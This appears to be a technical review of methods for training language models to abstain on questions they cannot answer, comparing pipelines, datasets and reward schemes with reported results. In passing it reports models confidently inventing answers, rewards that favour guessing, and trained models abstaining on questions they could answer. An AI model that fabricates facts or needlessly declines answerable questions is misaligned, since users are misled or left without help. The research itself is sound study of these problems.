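The passage can be wrong too. If it gave Wallegger's birthplace as Leoben, the judge would reject the correct answer, "Linz", every time, and the model would learn to say "I don't know" to a question it could answer. Meta acknowledges that pretraining text is not always correct or consistent, so it also collected a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

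### K2-Horizon's abstention data

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Its pipeline also generates questions from documents, but uses a very different method to determine which ones a model should abstain from answering.

The pipeline starts by collecting passages from openly licensed public sources, with a target number for each subject area. A language model writes six question-and-answer pairs per passage, each with a supporting quotation. Language models then check the questions and reject any that give away their answer, depend on unstated context or mention "the passage". The pipeline rewrites a rejected question up to twice. It then confirms that the passage supports the answer and removes near-duplicates.

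The K2 team calls the next step the abstention review. A language model reads the question, the answer, the evidence and details of the source, then either keeps the answer or labels the question [IDK], for "I don't know". Questions get [IDK] if the answer depends on a particular product, record, version or jurisdiction, or changes over time. "Where was Anton Wallegger born?" would keep its answer. "How many calories are in a serving of muesli?" would become [IDK], because the answer varies by brand. "What is the population of Linz?" would also become [IDK], but would keep its answer if it named a census year.

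The [IDK] label records that a question is underspecified. It doesn't measure what the model being trained knows, because the reviewer never sees that model's answers. The same labels therefore suit any model, which avoids the problem of borrowed labels, but they don't show where a model's knowledge ends. Wallegger's birthplace counts as answerable even if no model has learned it. The current population of Linz is labelled [IDK], so a model that knows the figure is trained to withhold it. That may be sensible, since the figure will go out of date, but it doesn't teach the model to recognise gaps in its parametric knowledge.

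A model's knowledge affects the pipeline's output only at the last step, when the model attempts each question four times with a prompt that allows it to abstain. The pipeline keeps fully correct answers and abstentions, and discards wrong and partly correct answers. For a question with a reference answer, this has nearly the opposite effect to Meta's rule.

| Four attempts | What K2-Horizon's pipeline keeps | What Meta's rule would do |
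|---|---|---|
| 4 right | 4 correct answers | Train the model to answer |
| 2 right, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | 2 correct answers and 1 abstention | Unclear |
| 4 abstentions | 4 abstentions | Nothing, if abstentions count as uninformative |
| 4 wrong | Nothing | Write an abstention |

The most important case is the last row, where the model gives a false answer on every attempt. Meta's pipeline produces a correction for these questions, while K2-Horizon's produces no example. K2-Horizon's abstentions on answerable questions come only from cases where the model already abstained at least once. Training on them can make the model abstain more often, but the data omits the questions that most need a new response.

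The second row also gives one question two different target replies. The K2 team wants this because a model may answer when confident and abstain when it decides it needs more context. Training on mixed targets can teach a model to predict its own success rate, as it did for Kadavath and colleagues' predictor. But here the mixture depends on how often the model abstained. If a model was right once and wrong three times, the pipeline keeps one correct answer and no abstentions, so the training data doesn't show that the model usually got the question wrong.

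### Whose ignorance the labels record

The description of the pipeline doesn't name the model that makes the four attempts. *K2-Horizon* lists two other developers' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, as the main source of tasks and example replies for supervised fine-tuning. If the abstention examples in that stage also came from them, the K2 models learned to abstain where DeepSeek or Kimi abstained. The same labels may also have been used to train models of very different sizes, since the versions with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters followed the flagship's fine-tuning recipe. The small models would then have been trained to answer questions that only a much larger model could answer.

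It is also unclear how strictly the K2 team applied the filter. They used all the example replies in the first and longer phase of supervised fine-tuning, without checking whether the replies were correct, then repeated only the correct ones in the second. Unless the abstention data was an exception, which they don't say, the first phase included the false answers that the pipeline was supposed to discard.

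Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because the model being trained writes the attempts. The K2 team trained a specialist copy of the largest model on 15,000 prompts, half about following instructions and half about recalling facts. Half of the factual questions were answerable and half were [IDK]. On an answerable question, an abstention scored more than a wrong answer and less than a right one, so the best reply depended on what the model knew. On an [IDK] question, only abstaining earned any reward.

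So about 3,750 questions rewarded the model for recognising a certain kind of question. The model could recognise many of them just from a missing date or a word such as "current". It could learn those clues well and still invent a birthplace for Wallegger.

### Scores by training stage

The K2 team reports no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the abstention data. It does report the largest model's scores at several stages on AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues' factual recall test. Non-hallucination is 100% minus the test's hallucination rate, which is calculated only over questions the model didn't answer correctly. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

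| Stage | Accuracy (%) | Non-hallucination (%) | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.5 | 15.1 | 65 |
| Specialist trained on instructions and abstention | 23.8 | 20.8 | 60 |
| After merging five specialists | 24.5 | 34.9 | 49 |
| Final model, after supervised fine-tuning | 23.0 | 74.7 | 19 |

The final model gives 46 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the starting model and almost as many correct ones, which is an excellent result by this report's measures. Supervised fine-tuning removed about 30 of those wrong answers, merging in four specialist models trained for other work removed another 11, and the stage that directly rewarded abstention removed only about five.

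That last stage used 330 billion tokens from a subset of the team's pipelines, most of them for skills other than abstention. It is unclear from the scores whether the abstention examples caused the improvement or the model picked up caution from the general style of DeepSeek's and Kimi's replies.

The pipeline's four attempts use the abstention prompt from AA-Omniscience, so a model trained on them has been trained on the test's prompt wording, though not on its questions. Some of the gain may therefore disappear when a user asks an ordinary question without inviting the model to abstain.

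*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 550-billion-parameter model, shows a different pattern, with non-hallucination on the same test rising from 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 46.3% after reinforcement learning across many tasks, and to 78.7% after the model learned from a group of specialists. One of those specialists had trained on abstention. NVIDIA doesn't report accuracy alongside these figures, so the model could also have given fewer correct answers. Again, there is no comparison without the abstention data, so it is unclear how much the generated questions contributed to either developer's high scores.

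### Errors in generated questions and labels

A question written from a passage may make sense only to someone who has the passage. For example, "In what year did the method appear?" is clear next to Wallegger's biography, but a reader without the biography can't tell which method is meant. K2-Horizon's checks target this fault, and the team also ran a separate validity filter over a set of abstention questions that NVIDIA had released. That set includes a question about the latest release of the Go programming language "described in the passage", with no passage supplied.

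The harm from such a fault depends on how the developer uses the question. Meta's rule assigns an abstention label when the model guesses at a meaningless question. Abstaining is reasonable there, but because the question is faulty, not because the model lacks the knowledge. If the training set keeps the reference answer instead, the model learns to state a fact that the question doesn't determine.

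The K2 team doesn't report how many abstention questions were faulty, but it does report that in another of its pipelines, which writes questions that require several long documents, 47,653 examples passed verification and about 145,000 failed, or about three failures for every success. Short factual questions should be much easier to write well, so this ratio isn't an estimate of their failure rate, but it shows that a later check can reject most of what a generator produces.

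Human-written questions have faults too. HotpotQA, which crowd workers wrote, includes a question about the tennis player "currently ranked World No. 1" and an event in 2017. K2-Horizon's abstention review would probably catch this question, so automatic review could also improve older human-written datasets.

#### Mistaken judges

A judge can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, and the effect depends on the labelling rule. Suppose a judge accepts one in 20 wrong answers, and a model answers a question ten times, wrongly each time. The judge has a 40% chance of accepting at least one of those answers. If the rule requires every answer to be wrong, the question then loses its abstention label. Drawing more answers to measure the model's knowledge more precisely makes this error more likely.

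In K2-Horizon's pipeline, the same judge would put false answers into the training data. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 23 right, which is about the K2 model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience. A judge that accepts one wrong answer in 20 would pass about four false answers along with the 23 true ones, so about one in seven of the answers kept would be false. If the questions were easier and the model got 80 right, the judge would pass only about one false answer. These errors are therefore most common on the obscure facts where abstention matters most.

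These calculations assume that the judge errs at random. If it rejects "Linz an der Donau" because the passage has only "Linz", it will probably do so every time the model gives that answer, so repeated sampling won't help. Using a judge from a different model family can reduce errors that the two models share. The K2 team required this in its multi-document pipeline, except in runs with a pressing deadline, but doesn't mention such a rule for its abstention data.

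#### Skewed topics

The documents determine what the questions are about. In Meta's pipeline, the questions follow the pretraining data's mix of subjects unless the developer deliberately chooses passages to change it. The K2 team sets a target for each subject. Of the 3,150 questions in NVIDIA's released set, 900 each come from medicine, law and the documentation of the Go programming language, so a model trained on the set gets as much practice with Go as with medicine.

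The model that writes the questions can also introduce bias. *K2-Horizon* describes two examples from work on other kinds of data. A model given a whole document tends to ask about the opening pages, and a model that invents web-browsing tasks without constraints drifts towards short look-up questions. To counter this, the team chose the passage, question type and difficulty outside the model. The same tendencies could make abstention questions too easy, because the main facts about a person usually come first in a biography and are also the ones other documents repeat.

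The choice of documents also affects how often the trained model abstains. Passages about famous people yield mostly questions the model can already answer, while passages from local archives yield mostly questions it cannot. Unless the developer balances the labels afterwards, changing the source can make the trained model more or less cautious without changing how well it distinguishes the two kinds of question.

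#### Repetitive replies

A model asked to write thousands of abstentions is likely to reuse a few phrases. K2-Horizon uses only the marker [IDK], so a program can recognise an explicit abstention without a judge. But the marker doesn't show users why the model abstained, such as whether the question needs a date or the model lacks the fact. A model trained on one fixed phrase may also learn to associate it with one style of question, so it is important to test the model on questions worded differently.

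When generating replies, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash often refer to a "desired oververbosity" level that no instruction in the example mentions. In one snapshot of the K2 team's synthetic data, 9.2% of examples did this. Many of the models used to generate data also call themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning. The team now rejects such examples automatically. It would be harder to filter out an abstention that gives a reason true only of the model that wrote it, such as "my training data ends in June 2025". The sentence looks fine, but the model learning from it may have a different cutoff.

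### What the computation replaces

An automatic pipeline replaces the people who would otherwise read documents, write questions, check answers and draft replies. This is attractive for long documents, where Meta's report calls human annotation largely impractical because reading them is so tedious. For tool use, Meta still relied on people to compare and correct the model's messages, but used synthetic data first to reduce the number of corrections people had to make.

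Some of this work is needed once, and some has to be repeated for every model.

| Work | Who could do it without the pipeline | Repeat for a new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose passages, write questions and reference answers | Annotators | No |
| Find questions that depend on a source or date | Editors | No, but facts go out of date |
| Sample the model's answers | Nobody else | Yes |
| Grade those answers | Annotators | Yes |
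| Assign "answer" or "abstain" | A program, from the grades | Yes |
| Write the abstaining reply | Annotators | Only if the wording is specific to the model |

Most of the computation has to be repeated for each new model. If each task takes a separate call, Meta's six steps with five samples need 17 calls per question: one to write the question, five to answer it, ten to judge the answers for correctness and informativeness, and one to write the abstention. Only the question carries over to a new model, so sharing a question bank saves one call in 17, though it also saves a lot of human effort.

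K2-Horizon's [IDK] labels are easier to reuse because they don't depend on any model's answers. The four attempts and their grading have to be repeated for each new model, and for later versions of the same model, since training can change which questions it can answer. The K2 team stores the date and address of each source, so questions whose answers may have changed can be found and rechecked.

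### Comparison with human-annotated data

The cleanest test would be to train one copy of a model on examples written by people and another on the same number of generated examples, then compare how well they abstain on new questions. Neither Meta nor the K2 team describes such a test for its abstention data. Meta did test how much synthetic long-document data to add to its training mixture, and settled on 0.1%, but it describes no similar experiment for knowledge probing.

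Two of the studies in earlier sections, by Cheng and colleagues and An and colleagues, used human-written trivia questions, but programs produced the abstention labels and every abstaining reply was a stock phrase. Their models still learned to abstain, so programs can evidently supply both the labels and the replies. Gekhman and colleagues used EntityQuestions, whose questions are generated automatically by filling templates with database facts, and their "I don't know" labels also raised selective accuracy. None of these experiments tested questions written by a language model, which can be badly worded or skewed towards certain topics.

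A fair comparison of human-written and machine-generated questions would need training sets that match in subjects and share of "I don't know" labels as well as size, with both sets labelled using the model being trained. Cheng and colleagues' Llama model could answer a much larger share of the questions in TriviaQA than in NQ. Training sets drawn from these two sources would therefore contain different shares of "I don't know", and the resulting models would differ in caution even though people wrote both sets of questions.

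## Questions about things that do not exist or cannot be solved

Questions about invented things can keep the same labels for every model. The "Kessling–Ortner reaction" doesn't exist, so "I don't know" is the right reply from any model asked who discovered it. The developer doesn't need a reference answer or repeated samples from the model. The same is true of problems that nobody can solve, such as a sum with a missing number.

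However, these labels don't show which real facts a model lacks. A model could learn to abstain on questions about the Kessling–Ortner reaction and still invent a birthplace for a real chemist. If every question with a strange name is labeled "I don't know" and every question with a familiar name has an answer, the model could also learn to abstain whenever a name looks strange. It would then abstain on real things that sound odd, and guess when asked for an obscure fact about somebody famous.

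### Invented names and rare ones

Invented examples are more likely to help if a model processes an invented name the same way as a real name it never learned. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for evidence inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about real basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of separate features, to find features that were active for one group but not the other.

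One feature was active for unknown entities of all four kinds. It was also active for invented names, such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men". Amplifying it in the smaller chat model made the model abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even on a question about a well-known player. Removing it from the weights made the model abstain much less often. The feature came from the base model, which had no chat training, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reuses a recognition mechanism from pretraining.

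Invented training data looks promising because invented names activate the same feature as unfamiliar real ones. But the feature depends only on whether the name is familiar, so it would probably not activate for a question such as where Michael Jordan's grandmother went to school, even if the model can't answer it.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, compared models' behaviour instead of their activations. They recombined pieces of real terms and names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They kept only those with no exact match in Dolma, an open collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books and papers. They asked eight models about invented concepts, rare real ones (at most 15 matches in Dolma) and common real ones (at least 500).

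Each of the 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type had one abstention rate for invented concepts, one for rare concepts and one for common concepts. Across these combinations, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare ones and at 0.322 with abstention on common ones. Abstention on invented concepts therefore predicts abstention on rare real ones fairly well, accounting for about 57% of the variation between combinations (0.755 squared). Some of this relationship must come from pooling models that abstain often with models that rarely do, and easy question types with hard ones. The lower correlation for common concepts suggests that a general tendency to abstain isn't the whole explanation, although abstention on common concepts may vary too little to produce a strong correlation.

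A correlation between rates can't show that a model abstains on the right questions, because abstaining on a rare disease it knows also raises its abstention rate. Jung and Gonen trained no models, so their result doesn't show that teaching a model to abstain on invented concepts would change how it responds to rare ones.

Human raters in the same study found the invented names of events, places and works less specific (2.64 on a five-point scale) than rare real names (3.62), which gives a model some chance of spotting the invented names by their form. The study also found that six models treated an invented concept as real in 16.2% of replies when asked whether it existed, but in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Training questions should therefore ask about the invented thing as if it existed.

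### HypoTermInstruct

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, built a training set of this kind, called HypoTermInstruct.

1. They took 909 invented terms from an earlier test and searched for each one in Google, Bing, Brave and Dolma, including versions with hyphens or a different word order. This left 676 terms.
2. Llama 3.1 405B wrote questions that combined a real term with an invented one. One asks how bad publicity affects a company's reputation during an "information cascade flux". The set also includes questions with only real terms.
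3. Three teacher models, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, wrote replies. For questions with an invented term, the prompt told them which term was unknown, and instructed them to explain the real term first and then admit to having no information about the other.
4. An automatic check kept a reply only if it mentioned both terms, admitted ignorance of the invented one and did not deny that the real one exists.

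Because the prompt identifies the unknown term, gaps in the teachers' knowledge don't affect the labels, though they might in K2-Horizon's data. The dataset has 31,487 replies to 11,151 questions on 20 topics. Training used one reply to each of 8,961 questions from 16 of the topics, and none of the invented terms in those questions appeared in the test.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel started with 68,856 general instruction-following examples and replaced about 13% of them with HypoTermInstruct, so the total stayed the same. They fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They drew 100 random training settings and ran each one on all four models with and without the new data, which made 800 runs, or 400 pairs. The table gives the median change within pairs, in percentage points.

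| Model | HypoTerm score | FactScore | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The HypoTerm score applies the same checks as step 4 to replies to questions about held-out terms. FactScore is the share of claims that a fact-checker can support in a model's biographies of real people. The paper's text gives median HypoTerm gains of 2.2 points for Llama and 26.5 for Gemma, which are higher than those in its table, and doesn't explain the difference.

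Gemma clearly learned the behaviour: its gain of 25 points is large, given that the best of 15 models without this training, Llama 3.1 405B, scored only 20.66% on the test. Llama 3.1 8B hardly improved. The medians may understate what a careful developer could achieve, because the random settings included learning rates too low to change a model much. But both models were trained with the same settings, so this doesn't explain why labels that are correct for every model helped Gemma much more than Llama 3.1 8B.

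FactScore is the most direct measure of whether the training helps with real things, and it rose by less than one point. The gain was statistically significant for all four models, so it is probably real, but it is much smaller than Gemma's gain on invented terms.

The losses on MMLU were significant for two models, and the safety losses were significant for the two base models. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel attribute the safety losses to the lack of harmful requests in the new data. A model that learns to admit ignorance and otherwise be as helpful as possible will tend to help with a harmful request on a subject it knows. They expect later safety training to reverse the safety losses but didn't test this.

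Over-abstention rose only slightly. On questions with real terms, the share of replies that explicitly professed ignorance rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points for Llama and 1.4 to 1.8 for Gemma. The share that ignored the terms fell by more, so the share of substantive replies rose in all four models. This is reassuring for ordinary terms such as "publicity". But the experiment didn't include real terms chosen because they sound invented, and a model that had learned to distrust odd names would wrongly abstain on those.

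#### Changes inside the models

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel also used simple classifiers to distinguish real terms from invented ones based on the models' activations. The classifiers were more accurate after the models had been trained, especially on activations from the later layers. So the training made the models represent the distinction more clearly, as well as reply differently.

They then compared the direction in the activations that separates real from invented terms with the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts and easy from hard questions. The cosine similarities were all within about 0.02 of zero. They conclude from this that a model can learn to admit ignorance without unlearning safety or knowledge. That evidence is weak, because two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude.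 The result therefore doesn't show that training kept the behaviours separate, and the safety scores fell anyway.

A comparison of the added weights may help explain why Gemma learned more. Gemma's added weights were similar whether or not it was trained on HypoTermInstruct, except in the output projection of the attention layers, while Llama's differed nearly everywhere. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that the new behaviour was spread thinly over weights that Llama also needed for following instructions. That would fit the slight fall in Llama's instruction-following scores, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish the cause.

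They also looked at the most likely next word at each layer. In a biography of the singer Liam Payne, the ordinary model became more confident in "actor" at the last layer, while the HypoTermInstruct model switched to "musician". In a law question, the ordinary model corrected itself at the last layer by choosing "not", but the HypoTermInstruct model did not make that correction. They present these cases only as illustrations.

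#### False claims in replies that abstain

HypoTermInstruct teaches models to give information about the real term and then admit that they don't know the invented one. The automatic checks cover the admission but not the accuracy of the information. Gemma's replies to these questions also became 42 to 49% longer, which leaves more room for mistakes.

Jung and Gonen found that such mistakes are common in models without this training. Of the 64 replies they read that counted as abstentions, 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those (17% of all the abstentions) contained something false. These replies can look careful. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" took place, Mistral 7B replied that it was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport and gave a date. A grader that checks only whether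 the model abstained would pass this reply.

### Teaching the fiction first

Prereq-Tune uses invented facts differently. In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) first teach a model some fiction, so they know which invented facts it has learned and which it hasn't. They teach it using adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer can train separately and attach or remove.

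1. A language model invents a person, say Avery Linwood, with a birthplace and other details. The developer has each fact reworded up to 15 times and trains a knowledge adapter on the results.
2. The developer freezes the knowledge adapter, attaches a second one, called the skill adapter, and trains it to answer questions about Linwood.
3. For abstention, the developer makes another version of the knowledge adapter from data that leaves out Linwood's birthplace. With this version attached, the target reply to the same question is "I don't know".
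4. The developer removes the knowledge adapters and keeps the skill adapter for use on real questions.

In symbols, where θ₀ stands for the original weights and L for the loss:

- Knowledge step: choose Δ_know to minimise L(θ₀ + Δ_know) on the invented facts
- Skill step: choose Δ_skill to minimise L(θ₀ + Δ_know + Δ_skill) on the questions
- In use: θ₀ + Δ_skill

This removes the shortcut. The target answer to "Where was Avery Linwood born?" is a town in one version and "I don't know" in the other, so the model can't predict the label from how strange the name is. It has to rely on whether the fact is in its weights. The developer also doesn't need to probe the model's knowledge to sort questions into known and unknown, because the training data determines which are which.

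Liu and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions about real things. They compared it with a version of R-Tuning that trains the model to answer "I don't know" to real questions it can't answer.

| Outcome | R-Tuning | Prereq-Tune |
|---|---|---|
| Known questions answered correctly | 53.20% | 54.94% |
| Known questions abstained on | 35.51% | 33.64% |
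| Unknown questions abstained on | 85.32% | 85.63% |

All three differences favour Prereq-Tune, but they are small and the paper gives no margins of error. If about half of the 2,152 test questions were known, each of the first two rates would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the differences. The safer conclusion is that Prereq-Tune did about as well as labels based on what the model knows. With both methods, the model still abstained on about a third of the questions it knew.

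A second experiment better tests whether training on fiction carries over to real knowledge, because all its training data was invented. Liu and colleagues reworded some facts 15 times, some 6 times and some once, and trained Llama to reply to questions about them with "I'm sure", "I think it might be" and "I don't know, my guess is", respectively. The model then used the surer phrases more often for real things whose Wikipedia pages had more views. Although it had learned to express doubt only from fiction, it applied this reasonably well to its own knowledge. Page views are only a rough guide to what Llama knows, though, and the paper doesn't report how often each phrase accompanied a right answer.

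Training on fiction without the knowledge step makes a model much less accurate. In biographies of real people, 32.7% of claims were true after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies, 15.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on invented ones, and 45.3% after Prereq-Tune on invented ones. The drop to 15.4% fits Kang and colleagues' account of guessing, since a model that has never encountered Avery Linwood can only learn to make up a life for her. The Prereq-Tune biographies were also shorter, averaging 16 claims compared with 21 after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies. Both methods therefore produced about seven true claims per biography, but Prereq-Tune produced about nine false ones instead of fourteen.

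Another danger is that the model learns to treat invented things as real. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models on confident documents about things that don't exist, then measured how much more probability a model gave to "real" for real things than for invented ones. The gap fell from 0.938 to 0.620. The probability of "real" for real things stayed at about 0.95, so the gap shrank because the models became more likely to accept invented things as real, whereas abstention training should make them less likely to.

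Prereq-Tune seems to avoid this by removing the knowledge adapter. Without it, the model correctly answered 3.99% of questions about the invented training facts. A model that had never seen those facts scored 3.93%, and one trained directly on them scored 58.01%.

### Mathematics problems with something missing

A problem can be impossible to answer even if it contains no unfamiliar names. Suppose someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. If the numbers start at 1, the erased number is 7. Without that condition, the erased number can't be determined, because the numbers could also be 27 to 44 with 37 erased. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) shows a model that assumed, without saying so, that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

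Researchers built SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math), a set of math problems that can't be solved, by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems. The model could delete a key fact, make one vague, add a condition that can't hold, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. It chose the method and could decline if no plausible change was possible. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's altered problems correct, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's. Even experts found the checking difficult, and their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.519).

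Reinforcement learning on ordinary problems made models less likely to abstain on unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8% on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems labelled by people. Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table shows the effect, with abstention rates on unanswerable questions in the first three columns and average accuracy on five sets of solvable problems in the last.

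| Model | Altered problems | UMWP | SelfAware | Solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

Three of the four models learned to abstain on most impossible problems and lost two to four points of accuracy on solvable ones. The smallest model needed a much larger share of altered problems in its training data, and abstained on about 90% of unanswerable questions when that share was 30%. When the share was 50%, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

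The SelfAware result is the most striking, because the models were trained only on mathematics and SelfAware's questions are about things like where aliens live. Song and colleagues take it as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they tested only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would have scored 100%. They report no results on factual questions that have answers. They also invited the model to say "I don't know" in every prompt, so the figures may be lower when a user doesn't offer that option.

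The training also gave the models no reason to learn which solvable problems were too hard for them. On solvable problems, the reward was based only on accuracy, which favours guessing. The reward did train the models to find the flaw in a flawed problem, but it was sometimes wrong, because about 13% of the altered problems were faulty. If such a problem still had an answer, the model got nothing for solving it and a point for giving up.

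### Similar questions that do have answers

A model can't rely on surface features if the training set contains answerable questions that look almost the same as the unanswerable ones. CoCoNot, a dataset from 2024, includes such answerable questions. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) describe it and use it for training in *Refusal Tokens*. The dataset has about 10,000 examples in which the model should decline and about 1,000 similar ones in which it should answer. The first group falls into five categories, which include incomplete questions, questions with no settled answer, and harmful requests. A model trained on the whole set therefore learns both abstention and refusal.

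The question "When did George Orwell write *The Invisible Man*?" wrongly assumes that Orwell wrote the book, which is by H. G. Wells. The same question about Wells would be a natural contrast. A model that had learned to treat questions about when a novelist wrote a book as suspect would get the Wells question wrong.

Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to begin each reply with one of two special markers, one for declining and one for answering. The model declines only if the probability of the declining marker exceeds a threshold, so a developer can change how cautious it is without retraining. When the training data included the contrasting questions, the model with markers achieved a better trade-off between correct and incorrect refusals than a model without markers.

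CoCoNot has only one contrasting example, which a model should answer, for every ten it should decline, so Jain and colleagues also built a balanced set based on the dates of news articles. Llama 3 70B wrote about 2,000 questions from articles published after its training data ended, which a model should decline, and about 2,000 from earlier articles, which it should answer. Both kinds are about real events and ordinary names, so a model can't use odd names to tell which questions to decline. But the labels depend on when a model's training data ends, so a developer would have to redo them for a newer model. The labels for the earlier articles also depend on what the model learned, since it may not have learned everything in them.

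## Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

Developers can score the replies a model writes during training, instead of labelling questions as known or unknown beforehand. What the model learns then depends largely on how many points an abstention earns compared with a right or wrong answer.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

The simplest reward gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply, so it favours guessing, as plain accuracy does. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that benchmarks scored this way also give developers who want high scores a reason to build models that guess.

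A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and an abstention earns a. A model whose chance of being right is p should answer if

p − L(1 − p) > a

which rearranges to

p > (a + L) ÷ (1 + L)

With L = 1 and a = 0, the break-even point is 0.5. Increasing the reward for abstaining to 0.3 raises it to 0.65. If abstentions score the same as wrong answers (a = −L), as in the first of Kang and colleagues' two rewards, the break-even point falls to zero and the incentive to guess returns.

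Kalai and colleagues propose stating a test's penalty for wrong answers in advance. Under their scoring, which is equivalent to Terven and colleagues', a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points for a chosen threshold t.

### Comparing replies to the same question

Most recent work on abstention rewards uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model writes several replies to one question, often eight.
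2. A judge gives each reply a reward, usually by comparing it with a reference answer.
3. The program converts each reward to an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises drift from the starting model.

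If the rewards are +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, a group of eight replies with six wrong answers and two abstentions has a mean reward of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each abstention then has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73. The table gives the advantages for this group and three others.

| Eight replies | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
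|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | – | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | +0.71 | −2.12 | −0.71 |
| 8 abstentions | – | – | 0 |

Training encourages abstaining when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group, and discourages it when the reverse is true. The break-even point is again a 0.5 chance of answering correctly, with that chance estimated from the model's own attempts.

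A right-or-wrong reward gives all eight replies in the first group the same score, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. It never gives an abstention a positive advantage, and in the third group it gives the abstentions −1.29, the same as the wrong answer.

Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 train a model in the same way as +1, 0 and −1. The rewards affect training only through the break-even point, which is the difference between the rewards for abstaining and for a wrong answer, divided by the difference between the rewards for a correct answer and for a wrong one.

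### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models using GRPO with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. They trained the models on questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, NQ and two sets whose questions require combining several facts. The table shows results averaged over the four test sets when the models had no documents to read. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all questions.

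| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 27% |
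| Qwen 2.5 7B | R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 59% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL made Llama abstain almost the same number of times, but only TruthRL improved its selective accuracy. This is good evidence that the reward taught the model which questions to decline, not just to decline more often.

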